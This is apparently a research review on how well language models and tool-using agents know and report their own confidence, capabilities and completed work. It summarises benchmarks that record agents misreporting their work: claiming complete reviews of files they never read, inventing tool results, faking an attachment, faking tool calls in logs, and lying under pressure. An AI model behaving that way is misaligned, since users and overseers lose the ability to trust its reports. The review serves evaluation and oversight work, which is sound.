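When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, they can't produce it but know they would recognize it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in six open-weight models, using definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. A model failed an item if it didn't produce the word in any of 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design.

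Models could usually pick the missing word out of four options. Among the failures with a clear result, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese. But a model can work out the answer to a multiple-choice question from the definition, so Xia and colleagues also gave the models the word's first letter (or first character, in Chinese). In English, the models then produced 62% of the missing words, compared with 11% after another 20 attempts without the letter. With a wrong first letter, they produced only 5%. In Chinese, the correct first character raised the figure from 4.5% to 34%.

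In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times when given a description of a country managing its foreign relations without consulting others. When given the letter *u*, it answered "unilateralism" all 20 times.

The models evidently had some usable knowledge of these words. Xia and colleagues can't tell whether the letter helped the models retrieve a word they had stored for that definition or only narrowed a search through words that might fit. Recognition was also much weaker under stricter tests, especially in Chinese.

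Before trying to name a word, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. Xia and colleagues tested how well this rating, and several signals computed from the same models, predicted whether naming would succeed:

| Signal | AUROC | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated feeling of knowing | 0.50–0.59 | A short reply before the attempt |
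| Probability of "yes" when asked the same thing | 0.52–0.70 | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | 0.58–0.72 | Access to the model's internal activity |
| Variety among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | Twenty attempts |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 | An answer, a second run and token probabilities |
| How often the other five models failed | 0.86–0.93 | Five more models |

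The stated rating was nearly useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, even when the models were instructed to use the whole scale. Part of the problem may be that the question asked about recognizing the word, while the score depended on naming it, and these models recognized most of the words they couldn't name. However, the probability of "yes" came from the same question and did somewhat better, so some of the model's information about its chances was apparently lost when it had to write a number.

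The two strongest signals from the model itself have an advantage because they use one or more attempts at the answer. The last row gives a reason not to call any of this self-knowledge. Other models' failures predicted a model's failures better than its own internal activity did, so the probes were probably detecting how hard each word is for models in general.

None of the signals reliably showed which missing words a model would recognize. The models could also reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue, but they did so about equally often for words they recognized and words they didn't. How often a model gave this reply seems to depend on its model family. In a wider group of models, Gemma-3-27B gave it 4 times in the English test and Mistral-7B gave it 1,468 times.

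### Choosing a way to measure confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is the simplest method, and it works with any chatbot. Asking after the model has answered works better than asking before. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, before it answered them and 0.79 afterwards.

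A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to stick with an answer as much as how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, but in most cases it predicted the later decision much better.

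This might be inevitable if the models simply withhold answers below some level of confidence, so Kumaran removed the part of their verbal ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was right (0.49). Stated confidence is therefore a reasonable way to forecast whether a model will stick to its answer, but it is risky to rely on it when deciding whether to believe that answer.

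Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions that the model answers directly. In the four models Kumaran tested, the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness. Its advantage over the verbal rating disappeared in models that reason first, where the verbal rating did better in four of seven comparisons. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the probability of the final letter no longer reflects earlier uncertainty. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the probability of a longer answer also depends on its wording and length. Many companies don't release token probabilities.

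Some newer models return a probability for each option as their normal output. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six of them and found AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.90. Users need to know about calibration too. Solar Decide had a slightly higher AUROC than Kev 4B, 0.81 against 0.78, but when it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 10.8% of the time. Kev 4B was wrong 3.0% of the time at that confidence level, though it reached that level on far fewer questions.

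Checking whether samples agree needs only the text of the answers, but the model has to answer each question several times. This method did well in the word-naming test, but a model can make the same mistake every time, as Qwen did with "isolationism". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 computing students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 attempts per question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement is therefore not a good enough reason to accept an answer, though it is still worth spending more time on questions where the samples disagree.

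The tester can also let the model choose whether to answer, instead of asking it to rate its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the team's score. Models were somewhat more likely to keep questions they had got right in an earlier test. After Ackerman controlled for clues such as topic and length, the correlation between keeping a question and having got it right was never above 0.3. Some models hardly ever passed, even to a teammate who was always right, so the choice reflects a model's reluctance to pass as well as its confidence.

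This method suits a finished product that will have to make the same choice. The tester should then tell the model how answers are scored. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses three and passing scores nothing, answering has a better expected score than passing only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Models can respond to such instructions. When Servajean and Servajean told GPT-5 that one of two answers was risky, it gave that answer less readily in all three tasks.

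Developers who control the system can train a separate component to estimate confidence. The one in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.88. 81% of all answers were right, compared with 95% of those with a score above 0.5. Accepting only the answers above that score would send about a quarter of the right answers to a person for checking.

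## Checking what a tool-using agent can do and has done

An *agent* is a model that does a job by calling tools, such as programs that search the web, edit files or send email. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, passes on its calls and returns the results. During a job, an agent may predict that it will succeed, imply that it has the tools it needs, relay what a tool returned and finally report what it did. These self-descriptions are easier to check than most because the harness can log every call and result.

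### Forecasting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Before writing any code, each model estimated its chance of solving each task. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

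They also tested whether the forecasts were good enough to act on. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. It could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half of the offers, which raised its earnings even though it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

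Longer jobs produced larger errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 software repairs that changed an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate copy of the model that did each repair estimated the repair's chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the job | AUROC before the job | AUROC after the job |
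|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 77% is its estimate for finished work. Its forecasts before starting were even worse, averaging 99%. For all three models, the estimates made before the job separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes the model reviewing it more confident.

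Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 percentage points for working code and 12 for broken code, so they were no better at separating the two. The other two models lowered their estimates more for broken code than for working code, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

Estimates made partway through a job were no more helpful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way into a job to 17% three-quarters of the way in, and it fell slightly more on the jobs that succeeded. In a similar experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because the Sonnet models rated their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read the unfinished work and look for signs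 of confusion.

### Noticing that a tool is missing

Some tasks are impossible, for example because the agent has to make a payment and has no payment tool. It's hard to write a test for this by removing tools at random, because the agent may find another way to do the task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FeasiGen, a method that looks for the tools a task requires.

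FeasiGen starts with a task and a fixed set of tools. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt the task, and FeasiGen keeps it only if all three succeed. It then lists the tools that each model used and finds the ones that appear on every list:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools the three models used, and C is the set they share. Suppose one model finds a flight by date, another finds it by price, a third looks up the customer's past trips, and all three then call the booking tool. Only the booking tool is in C, so FeasiGen removes it and leaves the rest.

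FeasiGen produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible from 2,327 originals. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In about half of the rest, another tool could do the same job. In one case, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine.

Cheng and colleagues then told nine models to check whether they had the necessary tools before starting and, if they didn't, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The *false-continue rate* is the share of impossible tasks on which the model fails to stop. Averaged over four sets of tasks, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Models used two to five times as much text when they carried on as when they stopped.

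In 91 of 100 cases that Cheng and colleagues checked by hand, the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They describe these answers as correct and suggest that the models had memorized them from public benchmarks. But the number of "correct" answers they list for each model equals its total number of false continuations, so the lists may include wrong answers.

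A low false-continue rate isn't enough to show that an agent knows what it can do, because an agent that stopped on every task would score a perfect zero. The tester also needs the *false-stop rate*, the share of solvable tasks on which the agent stops. GPT-5.5 stopped on 76.5% of the impossible tasks. If we count these as hits and false stops as false alarms, its sensitivity, d′, depends heavily on the false-stop rate. Here are two hypothetical cases:

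- If it stops on 20% of solvable tasks, d′ = z(0.765) − z(0.20) = 1.56.
- If it stops on 70% of solvable tasks, d′ = z(0.765) − z(0.70) = 0.20.

An agent with a d′ of 1.56 can tell possible jobs from impossible ones fairly well, while one with a d′ of 0.20 stops nearly as often on jobs it could do as on jobs it couldn't.

Cheng and colleagues don't report a false-stop rate, and their combined score for both kinds of task treats stopping on a solvable task the same as trying and failing. Their other results do give a rough upper limit. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the original tasks on average, so if it was working under the same instructions, it can't have stopped on more than 48.9% of them. That would put its d′ at about 0.75 or higher and rule out the 70% case.

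The instructions may also have caused false stops. FeasiGen kept 184 of the 209 tasks in the API-Bank set, so GPT-5.5 had solved at least 88% of that set while the researchers were looking for essential tools. Yet its reported success rate on API-Bank is only 45.9%, so the two figures must come from different runs or different scoring. If the instruction to check for missing tools caused the gap, GPT-5.5 was turning down many tasks it could do.

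The same gap affects the study's most striking improvement, a drop in the false-continue rate to as low as 2.6% when one model planned the job and another carried it out. Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on impossible tasks, so the planner may have stopped more often on any task, possible or not. A tester could check this with minimal pairs, running each task with and without the essential tool under the same instructions.

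### When a tool returns nothing useful

A tool can return a useless result even when the agent calls it correctly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for not answering, such as a policy against sharing balances.

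Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions like those of a working product. Of its 688 answers, 14.10% were dishonest. The rate varied greatly with the kind of failure:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
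| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model reported every failure that came with an error status. It gave dishonest answers only when the status was "ok" and it had to infer the failure.

Sethi and colleagues count both passing on an unusable value, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", and making up a figure like $4,182.30 as fabrication. Only the made-up figure would mislead a user, because the garbled one is obviously wrong. The published rates combine the two, so the 45.3% for redacted values may overstate how often a user would be misled.

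Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Other instructions to check the result helped less. They think the line works because it gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. None of the nine commercial and open-source frameworks they examined tells an agent what to do when a tool fails. With the standard instructions from CrewAI, one of the nine, about a quarter of the answers were dishonest.

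Every result in this benchmark was unusable, so the tester would also have to include usable ones to check that the new line doesn't just make the model write "FAILED" every time.

### Reporting a result when no tool has run

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examines a more basic failure, in which an agent reports a result from a tool that never ran. Gurram tested thirteen older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Invented tool use appeared in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's fixed rules for detecting it missed about a third of the cases an AI judge flagged.

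The harness was largely responsible. It was designed for the model to write a call, wait for the result and then answer, but it didn't stop the model after the call. Models often wrote the call and a final answer together, and the harness then accepted the answer and ended the job without running the call. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model received no tool result because no call was run. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of its runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it could use its built-in tool-calling format.

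The answers were still false, but a better harness would have supplied the real results in many of these cases. The rates therefore depend on both the model and the harness. Whether the tools are simulated seems to matter less. In a small pilot with four OpenAI models, agents invented results in 13.8% of jobs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Ordinary scoring can miss cases where a model makes up its tool use. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% on a set of 306 tasks when Gurram scored its answers by looking for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when he checked whether it had called the right tools and reported what they returned.

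In these runs, the harness also secretly changed one detail of each agent's first call, for example asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The results showed the wrong city, so the agent could have noticed and tried again. Of 516 tasks that agents had answered correctly without the change, they got 286 (55%) wrong with it. An agent can thus run a tool and report its result accurately but still give the user a wrong answer.

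### Reporting on finished work

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a job. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had reported actions it never took. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it. These figures can't show how common the problem is, because people post only about the false reports they catch. In the paper's survey of 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure that users rated as more serious were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

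OverclaimBench measures the problem directly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define an *overclaim* as a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. They don't assess whether the agent meant to deceive or its conclusions were right.

The benchmark has five jobs. The agent reviews the security of a billing service, the security of some cloud infrastructure, a payments program before its release, a collection of mathematical proofs, or a software team's backlog of tasks. Each job involves 100 to 519 files, few enough to fit within the text limit of every commercial model tested. The agent has to write a one-page brief and state how it did the review. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that someone had configured but switched off.

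Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Smyth and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if a tool result contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search result could meet this standard, but a filename alone couldn't. Even so, the agent left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). The standard avoids labelling runs incomplete just because the agent skimmed, but it also makes some poor reviews look complete. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

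Software counted the files. For the incomplete runs, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. It also decided which planted defects each report had identified.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
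|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the runs in the last two rows misleading. These runs make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and the share varied by model from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example they describe, Claude Sonnet 5 read one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

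These results also show that an agent's claim of completeness is unreliable on such jobs. Even if the agent claimed a complete review in all 366 complete runs, 409 of the 775 claims, or 53%, would be false. If it made that claim in fewer of the complete runs, the share would be higher.

When the judge labelled every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label all eight times in 91.1% of cases. Its labels are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong, and Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. False claims like Sonnet 5's are easy to recognize, but omissions require more interpretation. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced parts of the program. This was all true, but the model had not read 85 of the modules, and a reader might easily assume that it had.

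Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that read every file. The cause seems to be the unread files rather than the false claim, since agents missed almost the same share (57.5%) across all the incomplete runs. Agents that admitted skipping files gave their users a warning, but they missed the largest share of defects, perhaps partly because many of these runs involved the mathematical proofs, where the errors were hard to spot.

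In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate parts of the job to subagents or forbade it, with 600 runs in each condition. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the number of those with misleading reports from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

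The rates apply to demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably lead to overclaiming. An agent asked to check three files would probably overclaim much less often.

### What the developers report

Anthropic has tested how honestly its models summarize a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which relays figures from Anthropic's June 2026 report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

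That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The difference may be that a failed test leaves an error message in the agent's record, while a file the agent never opened leaves nothing. Similarly, when Gemini 2.5 Flash used broken tools, it reported every failure marked as an error but missed many that it had to infer.

Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false. This is a different problem from overclaiming, since nobody told the agents in OverclaimBench to make false claims.

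Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 also lists overclaiming success among the unwanted behaviours found in coding work.

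OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Claude Opus 5's results illustrate this. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday jobs in simulated apps, under pressures such as usage limits or warnings that poor results could end their use. An AI judge found few misleading reports from GPT-6 Astra and none from Opus 5 in the cases it could decide. But in OverclaimBench, Opus 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 36 of 100 runs.

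Zhang and colleagues also show why a tester shouldn't rely on task scores. In one task, agents had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

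### Comparing a final report with the log

To check an agent's report, the tester needs a log from the harness that the agent can't edit. It should include every call as the harness ran it, every result, and the work of any subagents. This precaution is necessary because agents have tampered with their records. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

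The tester then breaks the report into separate claims and writes down what the log should contain if each one is true. If the agent claims to have read a file, some of the file's contents should appear in a tool result. A filename or a message that the file compiled isn't enough. If the agent claims that all the tests pass, the log should contain a successful test run after the last code change. If it claims to have sent an email, the log should show that the email tool accepted the message, and the message should be in the sent folder.

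In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 modules of a program and added that this was "not a sample". The log contained text from only 175, so the claim was false. One of the other 46 modules contained the only planted defect that the review missed.

Even if an agent made a matching call, it may have used the wrong details or misreported the result. Gurram's software checks whether the agent called the right tools, whether the details of each call were right, whether the job left the calendar or other records in the correct state, and whether the values in the answer came from the right results. Zhang and colleagues count a result as available to the agent only from the turn after the tool returns it, and they note whether the agent later corrected a false statement.

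Checking claims one by one won't reveal what the agent left out. The tester also lists everything the user asked for and every error in the log, then looks for anything unfinished or unresolved that the agent's report doesn't mention. This check would reveal the 85 modules that GPT-5.6-terra hadn't read.

Evaluators need to score the accuracy of an agent's report separately from the quality of its work. In another OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 did an incomplete review of 240 proofs but reported it accurately, saying that it had read 74 of them line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its review.

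Software can count files and match values, but a person or an AI judge usually has to decide what a sentence claims. The tester can check an AI judge with minimal pairs, such as two reports on the same log that differ only in the stated number of modules the agent read (175 or 221). People should also label a sample of the reports to see whether they agree with the judge.

Finally, the test should include jobs that the agent finished. An agent that ends every report with "I may have missed some files" would never falsely claim a complete review, but its warning would be useless because it would appear just as often when the agent had read everything.

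## Checking whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

A log can show whether an agent's account of a finished job is true, but it has no record of situations nobody has tried. To check a claim such as "I sometimes give in when a user insists I'm wrong", a tester can create the situation and see whether the model behaves as it described. Even if it does, the description may only repeat what its training data contained about AI assistants in general.

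People often ask a model about itself because they can't test everything. An answer that is true of AI assistants in general won't help them choose between two assistants or find a fault that only one of them has.

### Taking the model out of the question

Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a person's self-report must beat an outsider's guess also works for models. Suppose a tester asks a model how often it would abandon a correct answer about chemistry, law and other subjects if the user disagreed, then measures how often it does. In the *generic-subject control*, the tester asks the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If those answers predict the model's behaviour just as well, asking the model about itself added nothing. In the *other-model control*, the tester uses what other models say about themselves to predict this model's behaviour. The tester can also give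 both the model and an outsider a record of the model's past behaviour. If the model knows something about itself that isn't in the record, it should predict its own behaviour better than the outsider does.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses all of these controls. Its nine evaluations cover behaviour such as giving in to users, demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. It tests six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are each run with and without reasoning and counted twice, for a total of 12. Each evaluation includes many situations, and the score is the correlation between the rates a model predicts for them and the rates the researchers measured. A model can therefore score well by predicting higher rates for the situations where it misbehaves more often, even if all its estimates are too low.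 If it gives the same estimate every time, it scores zero.

| Information supplied | The model about itself | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 for AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 for AI agents in general; +0.35 for other models' answers about themselves |

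When the models had only a description, their answers about themselves were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, said it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. Extra information helped, but the controls given the same information still did at least as well.

The +0.35 slightly overstates how well the other models did, because it comes from averaging their answers, which cancels some of the noise in each one. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. These correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the other models' behaviour, so the advantage for self-knowledge was only 0.02.

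These results mean little if the models all behave alike, because then there is nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was to know with this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The measured share was only about 0.04 for the test of which subjects a model finds hard, so a lack of self-knowledge there is unsurprising. It was about 0.10 for cheating on tasks, and higher for giving in to users and lying under pressure. The largest shares, up to about 0.97, were for demographic bias and two tests of whether agents break the policies they are given.

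On demographic bias, there was plenty for the models to know about themselves, but when they were shown the exact questions, the question about "you" and the generic one both scored +0.26. On both policy tests, the question about "you" scored 0.20 higher than the generic one. That could reflect a little self-knowledge, but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, or better. The models also saw only the start of each job, which makes a long interaction hard to forecast.

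Asking about "you" did make models' estimates more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave estimates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their estimates for AI agents in general. Where a high rate reflects well on the model, their estimates for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirming, but the effect is large compared with its margin of error of about 0.04.

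Models did better when they had to choose which of two situations would lead them to misbehave more often, which raised the correlation to +0.22 from a description alone. Blandfort and Pawar think this helps because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating number. A tester who has to rely on self-description should therefore ask for comparisons, though the improvement doesn't show that the answers are about the model giving them.

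The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error leaves room for a small improvement. Training had more effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts. The model predicted them more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and also saw gains, but the training changed that behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. The gains didn't carry over to other kinds of question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report how it will respond to one prompt because it works that out while reading the prompt, whereas it never works out its average behaviour across hundreds of situations.

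A model can also learn about itself from its own output, as any other reader of that output could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a study in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its temperature setting. A later study found that the answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at predicting their own temperature than that of other models.

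### A questionnaire for 25 models

A model can't rely much on general knowledge about AI assistants if the test is how it differs from other models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared 25 models using 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

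The models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because three AI judges agreed with the human ratings much better, at 0.51. On guardedness, where the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

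Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, but its margin of error includes zero, and models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words. The figure for any one trait is rough because there were 25 models, but the upper limit for the average of all five traits is only 0.18.

AI judges can make self-descriptions look more accurate than they are. On responsiveness, the models' descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges might have concluded that it worked.

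### Reporting an event inside the model

One way to test a model's report about its internal activity is to cause some of that activity, so that researchers know what the report should describe. In *concept injection*, they add a pattern to the model's activity and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a Claude model's activity when he asked it about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" and added the pattern later in the same conversation. He also ran *sham controls*, which used the same prompt but had no injection.

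Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, at the best injection strength and location in the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one, which puts the true rate of false alarms below about 3%.

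Most trials still failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern had affected what the model wrote but not its answer to the question. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may have made up the details, such as how the thought felt.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before that reply, the model tended to say it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on that earlier activity as well as the visible text.

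### When injection only makes the model say yes

An injected pattern might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the model didn't say "yes" more often.

A much smaller model failed a similar check. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and measured the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". They counted any rise above the model's usual level as a detection and got an accuracy of up to 97.3%. But at the setting that gave this accuracy, the log-odds rose about as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22), as for the question about injection (3.19). The usual level was −3.96, so the model still favoured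 "no" on average after the injection.

Across 40 combinations of strength and location, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the apparent detection was an artefact. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the same correlation and conclusion in the main text, but in an appendix they treat the correlation as confirming "genuine sensitivity" to the injection.

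The artefact reading is right. The shifts for the question about injection and for the control questions had a correlation of 0.999, so they rose and fell together, as they would if injection pushed every answer towards "yes". The correlation could be just as high if the shift were always twice as large for the question about injection, which would leave something to explain. But the two shifts were almost equal, with an average difference of about −0.01. The appendix relies on an average shift of −0.006 for the control questions, with a spread of 0.033. It seems to have mislabelled these figures, because the main text gives them for the difference between the two shifts.

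Llama did much better on forced choices, where a push towards "yes" can't help. As with blindsight, these tests revealed information that the yes-or-no question had missed. Hahami and colleagues injected a pattern into one of ten sentences, and at the best settings Llama picked the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. In another test, also at the best settings, it identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection 83% of the time. The ability disappeared when they injected the pattern at later layers.

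The later paper shows that training can improve this. Training raised the smallest Llama model's score at picking out the sentence from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over many settings. The researchers also say that the skill carried over to comparing strengths, but the score on that task rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%.

### Finding a fair control question

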